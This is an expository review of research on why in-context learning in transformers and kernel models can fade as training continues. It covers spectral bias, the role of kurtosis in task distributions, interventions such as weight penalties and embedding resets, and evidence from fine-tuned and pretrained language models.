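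The function that the kernel has to learn is a sum of components, much as a sound is a sum of frequencies. Each component has an eigenvalue, λ, and the kernel learns roughly a fraction λ/(λ + ζ) of it, where ζ shrinks as the training data grow. When ζ is 0.01, the kernel has learned 91% of a component with an eigenvalue of 0.1, but only 9% of one with an eigenvalue of 0.001. This tendency to learn components with larger eigenvalues first is called spectral bias.

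Turnbull and Simon used kernels that treat all directions alike. For these kernels, the components are approximately polynomials, and the simpler ones have larger eigenvalues. A polynomial's degree is the number of factors multiplied together, so y₁ × x₁ × x has degree three.

Kernel regression on noisy answers approximates the average answer for each sequence. When every sequence comes from one of the D training tasks, that average is M by definition. Everything the regression learns is therefore part of M, and nothing in the training data favours G.

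### A straight line through the memorising solution

A case with one coefficient shows how learning part of M can produce G. Suppose the training coefficients are 1 and −1, every x is 1, each context has a single example, and the noise variance is 0.25.

| y in the example | M's estimate of the coefficient | Best straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
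| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

M's estimates follow an S-shaped curve because even a fairly small y strongly favours one stored coefficient. If a learner can fit only a straight line to this curve, the best fit is 0.8 × y. This is exactly the ridge regression estimate, although the learner's target was M.

The slope of the line is the variance of the training coefficients divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance, or 1/1.25. It depends on the coefficients' spread, not their exact values, so a thousand coefficients drawn from a bell curve with the same mean and variance would give nearly the same line. To bend the line into M's curve, the learner needs y³ and higher powers, and the right weights on these terms depend on whether the coefficients take two values or follow a bell curve.

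When a task has several coefficients, the covariance replaces the variance and describes how much the tasks vary in each direction. The next statistics are skewness, which measures asymmetry, and kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are. A Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, is completely described by its mean and covariance. Its higher cumulants, the parts of higher-order statistics that lower-order ones don't determine, are zero.

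Turnbull and Simon prove a general version of this link. Replacing the list of training tasks in M's formula with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance gives ridge regression with that mean and covariance. M therefore differs from G because it uses the higher-order statistics of the training tasks. The mean and covariance also differ slightly, because M takes them from the training tasks and G takes them from the wide distribution.

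### The three phases

With d coefficients per task, the kernel's estimate after it has learned the first two useful kinds of component is approximately

ŵ ≈ μ̂ + [d / (L + d + 1)] × (Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ − (L/d) μ̂),

where μ̂ is the average of the training tasks. The prediction for the final input x is ŵ · x. (The formula assumes inputs with a variance of 1/d.)

In the first phase, the kernel has learned only μ̂, so it applies the average training task whatever the context contains.

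In the second phase, the model learns the term with Σ yᵢxᵢ, the sum of each input multiplied by its output. Multiplying this sum by the final x gives a degree-three term. Ridge regression starts from the same sum, Xᵀy, but then corrects for chance overlaps between the inputs, using the inverse of XᵀX + σ²I. With many random inputs, XᵀX is close to the same multiple of the identity matrix in every sequence, so a fixed number can replace the correction, which leaves the degree-three term.

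In the third phase, the kernel learns terms of degree five, seven and higher. It needs much more data to learn these terms because their eigenvalues are small. They contain products of several copies of Σ yᵢxᵢ and pull the estimate towards the nearest training task. The full pattern of skewness enters at degree five and that of kurtosis at degree seven.

The theory predicts that the second phase ends after roughly L²d²/2 sequences. This is about the number of products of two numbers that the kernel can form from a context, and it has to learn that none of them helps before it can fit the degree-three term. With 7 examples and 5 coefficients, this is about 600 sequences.

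Turnbull and Simon tested kernel regression with these values of L and d and 16 training tasks. The measured errors closely matched the calculated ones for up to 50,000 sequences. They also calculated the errors for up to 10¹² sequences, and in these results the error on new tasks rises again while the error on training tasks keeps falling. Running kernel regression on that much data is infeasible, so testing the third phase required a different experiment.

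### How much of ridge regression the degree-three term captures

For small noise, the degree-three term captures a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of G. With L = 7 examples and d = 5 coefficients, that is 7/13, or 0.54. With 96 examples and 3 coefficients, it is 96/100, or 0.96. If a true coefficient is 2 and the training tasks average zero, the estimate would average about 1.08 in the first case and 1.92 in the second.

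The kernel experiment looks better than one would expect from 0.54 because Turnbull and Simon adjusted the inputs so that XᵀX was the same for every sequence. This makes ridge regression itself a degree-three formula, so the experiment isn't a good test of how well the approximation works with ordinary random inputs.

Results from transformers also suggest that generalisation involves more than the degree-three term. Panwar and colleagues found that their transformer agreed with ridge regression at every prompt length when its error on new tasks was lowest. With 8 coefficients and 15 examples, the degree-three term captures only 15/24 of G, or about 0.63, so the transformer must have learned more than this term before it began to memorise.

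Turnbull and Simon have a possible answer. One degree-five component belongs to both G and M, and it adds a further

L(d + 1) / [(L + d + 1)(L + d + 3)]

of G. For 15 examples and 8 coefficients this is about 0.22, which brings the total to 0.84. They conjecture that networks with adaptable features learn this component early when the training tasks have little skewness. A shared component could also explain why some networks of Wurgaft and colleagues moved closer to G and M at the same time.

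### Why linear attention cannot show transience

Most exact theories of in-context learning study linear attention, a simplified form of attention that leaves out the exponential step that turns similarities into weights. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, reduced its prediction to a weighted sum of the entries of

H = x × [(d/L) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, (1/L) Σᵢ yᵢ²].

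Training changes only the weights on these entries. Each entry is a sum of products of three numbers, so the prediction has degree three however long training lasts. M needs exponential weights on the stored tasks, which a degree-three formula can't produce. Turnbull and Simon point out that linear attention can't show transience because it can never reach M, the solution that would replace G.

Linear attention still depends on task diversity. Lu and colleagues measured the gap between its error on new tasks and its error on training tasks. With very long contexts and large training sets, the gap shrinks steadily as tasks are added and vanishes once the number of tasks, D, exceeds the number of coefficients, d. With fewer tasks than coefficients, the training tasks leave some directions uncovered, and the model never learns to estimate the part of a new task that lies in those directions.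 For example, 50 tasks with 100 coefficients leave at least half of the directions uncovered. The model therefore memorises which directions the training tasks cover, rather than the tasks themselves.

With 8 coefficients, this threshold would be roughly 8 tasks. Raventós and colleagues' main transformer, also trained on tasks with 8 coefficients, had a threshold above 16,384 tasks. The need to cover all the directions can therefore explain only a small part of why transformers need so many tasks.

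Lu and colleagues also found that adding training sequences can temporarily increase the error on new tasks. The error on new sequences from the training tasks rises too, so this isn't transience. Both errors peak when the number of sequences is about equal to the number of trainable weights.

### A U-shaped error curve with a different cause

Lee (2025), in *Prior Forgetting and In-Context Overfitting*, simplified linear attention even further, to a model with two adjustable numbers. The tasks come from a Gaussian with a nonzero mean μ, and the model's estimate is

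ŵ ∝ αμ + κw,

where w is the task behind the examples. The strength of α shows how much the model relies on what the tasks have in common, and the strength of κ shows how much it relies on the examples. Both grow early in training. Later, κ keeps getting stronger while α fades towards zero. The training loss falls throughout, but the test loss falls and then rises. Lee saw the same two curves in a full transformer.

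The test loss rises here because the model relies more on its context. In transience, which looks similar, the model instead replaces what it infers from the context with stored tasks. This test is unusual because the examples come from one task and the correct answer from another. Suppose the average coefficient is 1, the examples have a coefficient of 1.5, and the correct answer requires 0.5. A model that uses the average is wrong by 0.5, while one that follows the examples is wrong by 1.

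Lee's result corresponds more closely to the move from the first phase to the second in Turnbull and Simon's account. In their formula, the weight on the average task drops from 1 to (d + 1)/(L + d + 1) when the kernel learns the degree-three term, where L is the number of examples and d is the number of coefficients. The new weight is 0.46 with 7 examples and 5 coefficients, and 0.04 with 96 examples and 3 coefficients.

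### Transience in a network that cannot learn features

Turnbull and Simon used random-feature networks to reach the third phase. The first of each network's two layers computes thousands of random features of the sequence, and training changes only the second. These networks behave much like kernel regression but can train on far more data.

Networks with 8,192 features went through all three phases when trained on 8 tasks, with 4 coefficients per task and 5 examples per context, for more than 3 billion sequences. Their error on new tasks fell below M's between about 100,000 and a million sequences, as they learned the degree-three term. It started to rise again after about 10 million, as they learned higher-degree terms. The formula L²d²/2 gives only 200 sequences for this case, so it is a poor guide to how long gradient descent takes.

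These networks have no attention and can't form an induction head or any other new circuit. A network can therefore learn linear functions in context, and later lose that ability, without circuits or learned features. Learned features may still make the process much more efficient, as Turnbull and Simon accept.

Another experiment used a network trained on just four tasks with three coefficients each. The tasks were chosen to have zero mean and the same variance in every direction, which places them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Each context had 96 examples, so the degree-three term should capture 96% of G. The network began to generalise after about a million sequences and became nearly perfect on new tasks. It showed no sign of memorising after hundreds of millions of sequences, although the theory predicts that it eventually would.

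This was a single run, and the result probably doesn't apply to transformers, which usually go straight to M when trained on very few tasks because they can learn features that make memorising easy. The experiment shows that four tasks can contain enough information for a learner to generalise, provided memorising is slow.

Turnbull and Simon also varied D from 1 to 1,024, with 8 coefficients and 15 examples. As with transformers, the networks performed like M on new tasks when D was very small and moved towards G as D grew, until D reached about 64. But Turnbull and Simon stopped each run once the network had nearly learned the degree-three term, so the improvement came from a better estimate of the covariance, not from slower memorising. Four tasks, for instance, differ along at most three of the eight directions, so the network can't learn to estimate the others.

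### Removing kurtosis from the training tasks

A random sample of tasks is never perfectly Gaussian. Its deviations from a Gaussian shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√D, where D is the number of tasks, so quadrupling D halves them. In most experiments, adding tasks therefore also makes the set more Gaussian. Turnbull and Simon separated these two changes by varying the statistics of the tasks while keeping their number at 256.

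The transformers had 12 layers and trained for 300,000 steps of 64 sequences each, with 8 coefficients, 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25. Every set of tasks had a mean of exactly zero and exactly equal variance in all directions. Two of the sets contained the negative of each task, which removes skewness and every other odd-order statistic. An optimiser then adjusted the tasks in those two sets to reduce or remove the kurtosis.

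| Training tasks | Size of skewness | Size of kurtosis | Behaviour on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | about 1.6 | 5.2 to 5.7 | Generalises, then memorises |
| Symmetric, reduced kurtosis | 0 | 2.4 | Generalises for longer before memorising |
| Symmetric, kurtosis removed | 0 | below 0.002 | Generalises throughout the run |

(Sizes combine all the entries of each statistic and measure the difference from a Gaussian.)

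The theory predicts this order. Once the odd-order statistics are removed, the first term that can help with memorising is the degree-seven term for kurtosis. Removing that as well leaves only terms of still higher degree. M's error on new tasks was similar for all three sets, so a change in M alone doesn't explain the timing.

The cleanest comparison is between the two symmetric sets. The random sample differs from them in both skewness and kurtosis, and either could explain why it is memorised faster. A symmetric set with the random sample's kurtosis would have separated these effects. The runs also lasted only about 19 million sequences, so they show that removing kurtosis delays memorising considerably, but not that it prevents it.

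### Whether the number of tasks matters

Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalisation depends on how Gaussian the training tasks are, not on how many there are. The transformer experiment shows that the shape of the task distribution matters, because it changed the shape while keeping the number of tasks, D, fixed. It is weaker evidence that the number doesn't matter. Showing that would require changing D while keeping the relevant statistics fixed. The tetrahedron experiment comes closest to this, but it used a network that memorises very slowly.

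A Gaussian is also the right standard only when the wide distribution is Gaussian. The networks that Raventós and colleagues trained on many tasks from a Laplace distribution must have learned more than the mean and covariance, yet they still generalised. A broader claim could be that a model generalises while the statistics it has learned from the training tasks are close to those of the wide distribution. Training on more tasks would help because more of those learned statistics would be accurate.

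### How this fits with circuits and the Bayesian formula

Turnbull and Simon's account offers an answer to why a network that falls short of M arrives at G, the question that Wurgaft and colleagues' theory handles least well. In this account, G is roughly M without its complicated parts. A network that stored only half of the tasks would also fall short of M, but representing even a partial list requires high-degree terms, so a learner biased towards low-degree terms would reach something like G first.

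Turnbull and Simon also stress that they fit no curves to training runs, whereas the Bayesian formula has three fitted numbers. This is an advantage for kernel regression, where they calculate the whole error curve from the kernel and the data. For transformers, however, they predict only which sets of tasks lead to memorising sooner, not when. The Bayesian formula successfully predicts transformers' outputs at specific training times.

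The kurtosis experiment could also test the Bayesian formula. All three sets contain the same number of tasks and coefficients, and a symmetric set should, if anything, be easier to compress because half of its tasks are the negatives of the other half. The complexity penalty therefore shouldn't delay memorisation on the symmetric sets. For the formula to predict the delays without new fitted numbers, M's advantage over G on the training tasks must shrink when kurtosis is removed, which researchers could check by calculating it for each set.

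The circuit evidence is harder to reconcile with there being only one solution. In the Markov-chain networks of Gibson and colleagues, the second layer selects matching positions for G but averages over the whole sequence for M, so the circuit for G isn't an unfinished version of the circuit for M. However, Turnbull and Simon's claim is about which function the model computes, and a transformer could approximate the simple parts of M with one circuit and the rest with another.

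Kernel regression also can't reproduce the influence of starting weights, because it has only one solution for a given kernel and dataset. Near the boundary between memorising and generalising, transformers trained on the same tasks from different starting weights can end up with different circuits. Which circuit forms probably depends on how features develop during training. Higher-order statistics could still add to the explanations based on speed by suggesting why some sets of tasks take longer to memorise than others.

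### Limits of the account

The theory covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Turnbull and Simon believe generalisation has the same cause in other settings, but they don't try to show this. They haven't proved their approximation for the kernel's components in general, although it agreed well with numerical checks on several kernels. The work is a recent preprint, and its transformer experiment used one architecture and one value of D.

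Urns look like a promising next case. For a fixed number of balls, G's prediction for a colour is a straight-line function of how often that colour has appeared, whereas M's is a curve that depends on the stored mixes. A learner that fits the simplest parts of M first might therefore pass through something close to G, as in regression.

Classification is harder to explain this way, because copying a label from the context fully solves the training task in Singh and colleagues' first experiments on transience. Copying therefore can't be an incomplete version of recall in the way ridge regression is an incomplete version of dMMSE.

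## What prolongs the generalising behaviour, and whether language models lose it

If in-context learning disappears because stored answers eventually predict the training data better, it should last longer when those answers are harder to store or have a smaller advantage. Two earlier results fit this prediction. In-context learning persisted in a small network when the final image exactly matched one in the context, and transformers generalised for longer on regression tasks with little or no kurtosis. Other experiments have changed the loss, the size of the network or the way it stores information.

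### A penalty on large weights

In their 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues tried L2 regularisation, which adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a constant, to the loss. As they raised the constant, in-context accuracy declined more slowly, until it no longer declined during their runs. In some of these runs, recall faded instead. With constants above 0.0001, in-context learning faded again and recall never developed, probably because the penalty was too strong for the network to learn properly.

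They concluded that copying a label from the context takes smaller weights than recalling it. If so, even a small constant can matter. Suppose the squared weights needed for recall add up to 1,000 more than those needed for copying. With a constant of 0.0001, recall adds 0.1 more to the loss than copying does. If recall raises the probability of the right label from 0.90 to 0.99, that lowers the loss by only 0.095, so copying would have the lower total loss.

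Singh and colleagues also penalised one part of the network at a time. In-context learning still faded when they penalised only the attention layers. It persisted better when they penalised only the feed-forward blocks, or only the image encoder, which turns each drawing into a vector. Earlier research found that language models store facts in their feed-forward blocks, so the penalty probably helped by making labels harder to store.

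These results support the idea that the two methods compete. They are weaker evidence about why in-context learning fades in ordinary training, because here the experimenters themselves put recall at a disadvantage. The remedy also has a serious drawback, since the networks that kept in-context learning had little or no recall, and a useful language model needs both.

### More characters, skewed data and wider networks

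Changing the data delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of drawings per character from 10 to 15 and then 20, in-context accuracy reached a higher peak but fell faster afterwards. They also compared two training sets, each with 256,000 labelled drawings. In-context accuracy peaked higher and declined more slowly with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each than with 1,600 characters and 160 drawings of each.

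Both changes make labels harder to store, which fits the speed view. But more varied drawings are harder to match in the context, which may be why adding variety eventually stops helping.

Skewing the character frequencies prolonged in-context learning, but only up to a point. In-context learning peaked much later and then declined slowly with a Zipf exponent of 1, but never appeared with an exponent of 2. At an exponent of 2, the ten most common characters make up about 94% of the data, compared with 37% at an exponent of 1, so a network can do very well by memorising their labels.

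Singh and colleagues also lengthened the vector that the network keeps at each position, which raised the peak of in-context learning and slowed its decline. To find out why, they trained other networks on data that could be solved only by recall or only by in-context learning. Longer vectors consistently improved recall but not in-context learning, so they probably helped in the original experiment by reducing interference between the two methods.

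A larger network can also lose its in-context ability more easily. On urns and Markov chains, wider networks memorised more tasks. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) widened only the image encoder, from 64 numbers to 512, and compressed its output back to 64 before the transformer. In-context learning almost disappeared and recall improved greatly. A better encoder makes a drawing easier to recognise without any context. Longer vectors inside the transformer instead give both in-context learning and recall more capacity.

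### Resetting the word vectors

Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, used a more direct way to stop a network from memorising. A language model looks up each token (a word or part of a word) in a table of vectors called embeddings. The table is part of the model's weights, so training can store facts in it, such as that "dog" is usually a noun.

Anand and colleagues tested whether a network could use a word whose embedding contains no such information by replacing the word's embedding with random numbers. They call this ability structural in-context learning. A network can use context well with familiar words and still fail this test.

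They trained a small network on sequences such as "dog is happy", followed by a query word from the sequence. If the query was the noun, the network had to answer "happy dog dog", and if it was the adjective, "happy happy happy". The network could identify the noun from the word order or from the word's embedding. A tenth of the words could be either nouns or adjectives, which gave the network a mild incentive to use the order. Without these ambiguous words, it never learned to use context.

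At first the network could handle words with random embeddings, but it soon lost this ability, however skewed the word frequencies were. L2 regularisation didn't prevent this. The researchers then replaced the whole embedding table with new random numbers every 1,000 steps, a technique called active forgetting that an earlier team had developed for adding languages to a model. Accuracy on words with random embeddings became nearly perfect.

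Each reset erases what the embedding table has stored. It also makes knowledge stored elsewhere in the network unusable, because a later layer that recognises "dog" by its old embedding can't recognise the new one. A method based on word order works with any embedding, so it still works after a reset. The resets also make random embeddings a normal part of training, so a new word is no longer an unfamiliar kind of input.

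The resets also prevent the network from keeping useful knowledge about words, so Anand and colleagues stopped them partway through training. The network then memorised common words and still used word order for rare and new ones. This fits the speed view, because a method that already works well leaves little error to drive memorising. But if memorising always takes over given enough training, the result might not last, and the experiment doesn't rule out a much later decline.

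Neither forgetting nor L2 regularisation reliably prolongs in-context learning. Chen and colleagues tested L2 regularisation and a version of forgetting on Omniglot, and both did worse than an ordinary transformer. But those runs lasted 100,000 steps, whereas in-context learning in Singh and colleagues' original experiments peaked only after 500,000, so a method that mainly slows a late decline would have had little chance to help.

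### Reusing layers

Kapl and colleagues tested two ways of building a deep network from a few layers. A looped network applies the same block of layers several times, so 4 layers used three times give a depth of 12. A grown network starts with 4 layers and gains duplicate layers during training, reaching 8 layers at step 50,000 and 12 at step 100,000. The copies then train separately.

On Omniglot, the looped and grown networks both kept more in-context ability than an ordinary 12-layer network, but they were worse at recall. When the labels changed in every sequence, which made recall useless, they learned to use context earlier than the ordinary network did. Faster in-context learning and slower memorising would both prolong the generalising phase, so this also fits the speed view.

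However, the grown network's results may come from starting shallow rather than from reusing layers, since it performed much like an ordinary 4-layer network on both tests. The looped network recalled far less than the grown one, perhaps because it has fewer separate weights.

The effect of depth itself varies across experiments. Chen and colleagues found stronger in-context learning with 12 layers than with 4, Kapl and colleagues' comparison implies the opposite, and Singh and colleagues saw no clear trend. The experiments also differed in data and training length, and either could matter when the ability rises and then falls.

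Kapl and colleagues also trained language models with about 3 billion weights, all on the same 100 billion tokens. Predictions improved more over the course of a text in the looped and grown models than in the ordinary one, partly because both were less accurate on the first tokens. The grown model overtook the ordinary one at around token 1,000, while the looped one remained behind. On school mathematics problems, the grown model's lead increased with more worked examples and reached about 7% with eight. These comparisons suggest that growing a model can improve its use of context, but they don't test whether that ability fades.

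### Separate representations for context and items

Chen and colleagues suspected that the conflict arises because a transformer uses the same vectors to represent both an item and the information about it in the context. In networks that were good at recall, the vectors for drawings of the same character formed tight clusters, but the label shown in the context barely affected them. In networks that were good at in-context learning, the label shifted the vectors, but those for different characters overlapped.

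They therefore designed a network with two encoders. One turns each drawing into a vector without using the context. The other takes the labelled examples and produces a vector for each class in them. The network also stores a vector for every class, but for classes in the context it uses the second encoder's vector instead. To score a class, the network takes the inner product of the class's vector and the drawing's vector, multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

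This wasn't enough by itself. During training, the context encoder learned to do little more than reproduce the stored vectors. To prevent this, the researchers added noise to the class scores and increased its variance over time. Some of their results after training with different initial noise settings were:

| Initial noise setting | In-context accuracy | In-weights accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 55.12% | 99.62% |
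| 3 | 81.91% | 95.31% |
| 5 | 91.15% | 89.30% |
| 9 | 86.01% | 72.62% |

Guessing would give 50% on the in-context test, so the network without noise had almost no in-context ability. It still had separate encoders, which is evidence against the idea that shared representations are the main cause of the conflict. More likely, separate encoders let a network have both abilities, but training still favours stored answers unless something interferes with them.

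The design also helped when word vectors from three Llama models replaced the drawings. Ordinary transformers stayed at about 50% on the in-context test, while the new design reached 65% to 80% and still recalled at least 94% of labels. But these are classification tasks with fixed label sets, and the researchers demonstrate the approach only for problems with a single answer. The runs were too short to show whether both abilities would last for tens of millions of steps.

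### Unfamiliar words in language models

Without M and G, researchers can't measure relative distance in language models, so they test particular abilities instead. The results bear on three separate claims. The first is that a narrow form of in-context learning fades during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The second is that fine-tuning, further training on a smaller dataset, erodes in-context learning. The third is that the general ability to pick up a task from a few examples fades in large models.

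The evidence for a narrow loss comes from Anand and colleagues, who studied the MultiBERTs, language models that learn by filling in missing words and have public checkpoints saved throughout pretraining. They replaced the noun and adjective in sentences such as "The dog is happy" with random embeddings. A person who reads "the gluck is wug" can tell that "gluck" is a noun, and they tested whether the models could do the same.

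To find out, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish nouns from adjectives in ordinary sentences using a model's internal vectors. On the random words, the probe's accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fell to chance. They also tested it on sentences with the noun and adjective swapped, such as "The happy is dog". As pretraining continued, the probe relied more on a word's usual part of speech and less on its position.

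A probe gives only indirect evidence. This one learned from ordinary words, so it may have relied on their usual part of speech once the vectors clearly encoded it, even if the vectors still contained information about position. But Anand and colleagues also tested the actual answers of the small network trained from scratch, and found that it lost the same ability. They report a similar loss in Pythia-1.4B, a language model that predicts the next token.

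There is reasonably good evidence that some language models lose the ability to handle words they have learned nothing about. This matters for very rare tokens, which can make otherwise capable models behave strangely. The same evidence gives much weaker support for a broader decline, because the small network usually kept some ability to use context with familiar words.

Fine-tuning can also teach this ability. Anand and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 large on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps and gave about 10% of the tokens random embeddings at each step. Afterwards the model was much better at simple logical arguments about an unknown word, and it did about as well as before with familiar words. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text didn't help.

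### What fine-tuning does to in-context learning

Chan, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion weights, on eight questions about where people live. Four used real names and cities, such as Kaitlyn living in Kingston, and four used invented ones. The model learned all the real pairs but got half of the invented ones wrong.

The researchers then put a different answer in the prompt, for example that Kaitlyn lives in the imaginary city of Kjheergg, and asked where she lives. The original model always answered Kjheergg. The fine-tuned model sometimes answered with the stored city, and even when it followed the prompt, it assigned the stored city a higher probability than before fine-tuning.

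This is the swapped-label test in ordinary language, with a similar result. It shows that a few memorised facts can override the context when the two disagree. The questions covered only the eight memorised facts, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning damaged the model's use of context on other subjects.

Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence in *Contrast Matters*. They fine-tuned four open language models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, to translate from English into four languages. Most of their methods put up to five translated sentences in the prompt before the sentence to translate. The methods differed in how the researchers chose these examples.

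| Examples during fine-tuning | Use of context afterwards | Knowledge stored in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Declines steadily, with little benefit from a closely related example | Strong |
| Most similar to the target | Remains strong, but with more blind copying | Weaker |
| A mixture | Remains strong | Almost as strong as with random examples |

The mixture included prompts with only random examples, only similar examples, or one similar example among random ones. It also included some paraphrases of the target sentence. The model therefore had to learn both when an example was useful and what to do when none was.

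Surprisingly, when the prompt contained a closely related translation, models fine-tuned with random examples did worse than models fine-tuned without any. Random examples seldom help with the target sentence, so training rewards the model for ignoring them. They act much like the non-bursty sequences in the Omniglot experiments. The decline therefore differs from the original case of transience, where every context contained the right answer.

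Malu and colleagues tracked these changes with three measurements. For in-context learning, they put a paraphrase of the target and its correct translation among random examples, then measured how closely the output followed that translation. For copying, they shuffled the translations so that they no longer matched their sentences, and checked whether the model reproduced one anyway. For in-weights learning, they compared the model's output when given random examples with its output when given none. This score is hard to interpret on its own, because a model that ignores its context will score highly even if its translations are bad, but translation quality supports the same overall pattern.

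Results were broadly similar when models turned questions into database queries or commands, although similar examples did less harm in the database task because close matches were scarce. The claim about fine-tuning has the strongest support of the three because it rests on direct experiments with several modern models. But the mixed examples show that the erosion isn't inevitable.

### Few-shot ability during pretraining

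*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether general few-shot ability fades. Yin and Steinhardt tested seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion weights) at eight checkpoints of a 143,000-step pretraining run, measuring how often each model could complete a new case after ten examples of a task.

Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, and their average strength then levelled off or fell slightly. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time but kept rising until the end of training in all seven models. These results do not resemble the rise and fall in the Omniglot experiments.

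The slight weakening of induction heads didn't mean the models were losing in-context learning. From about step 16,000, another kind of attention head, the function-vector head, became steadily stronger. These heads carry a compact code for the task, such as "give the opposite". To find them, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts and checked whether the right answer became more probable.

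Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and the researchers never saw the reverse. They suspect that induction is a simpler method that helps the function-vector method form. In 12 language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads that had little function-vector activity reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads.

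These findings are strong evidence against a general decline in Pythia over this length of training. But a model could keep getting better at few-shot tasks while it moves from G towards M. The Marie Curie prompt, for example, only requires the model to perform a familiar task. Function-vector heads might work like the task recognition head on Markov chains, by selecting tasks that appeared often in the training text, although Yin and Steinhardt don't test this.

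A stricter test would measure accuracy across checkpoints on rules that are very unlikely to occur in the training text. If that accuracy fell while accuracy on common tasks kept rising, it would look much more like transience. None of the experiments described here shows such a fall in general few-shot ability, so the claim that language models lose it remains speculative.

### Why diverse text might delay the loss

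Singh and colleagues suggested that language models hadn't shown transience because language has very many different items with highly skewed frequencies, and both properties delay it. The theories in earlier sections support this explanation, but the argument that follows is an inference from small experiments, and no one has measured the effect in a large model.

In the earlier example based on Chan, Chen and colleagues' selector, the network switched to a stored answer at the 25th example. At that rate, the switch would take 25 billion words of training for a fact that appears once in a billion words, and 25 trillion for one that appears once in a trillion. Training ten times longer extends the switch only to facts that are up to ten times rarer, and language always contains rarer ones.

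The Bayesian formula gives a similar answer. Suppose a more varied training set makes the complexity penalty 100 times larger and cuts M's advantage in loss to a tenth. The ratio of penalty to advantage then grows 1,000-fold, and with α = 0.5 the crossover comes a million times later, so a crossover at 40,000 steps would move to 40 billion.

Removing duplicate text from the training data wouldn't remove the risk of losing in-context learning, because common facts would still recur. Singh and colleagues trained networks on sequences drawn from about 10²⁷ possibilities, so the same sequence rarely appeared twice, but the networks still lost in-context learning because the same 1,600 labels recurred.

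Language also differs from these experiments in a way that could preserve in-context learning indefinitely. In the Omniglot data, a network that had memorised every label no longer needed the context. But a novel introduces characters who don't exist anywhere else, and a report may contain figures first published that day. A network can't memorise these in advance, so using the context keeps reducing the loss.

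If these theories apply to language models, a model would be unlikely to lose in-context learning all at once. Stored answers would override the context first for common facts and then gradually for rarer ones, but the model would still use the context for new information. Fine-tuning on a small dataset makes a broader loss much more likely, because the same few facts recur often and the context may add nothing.
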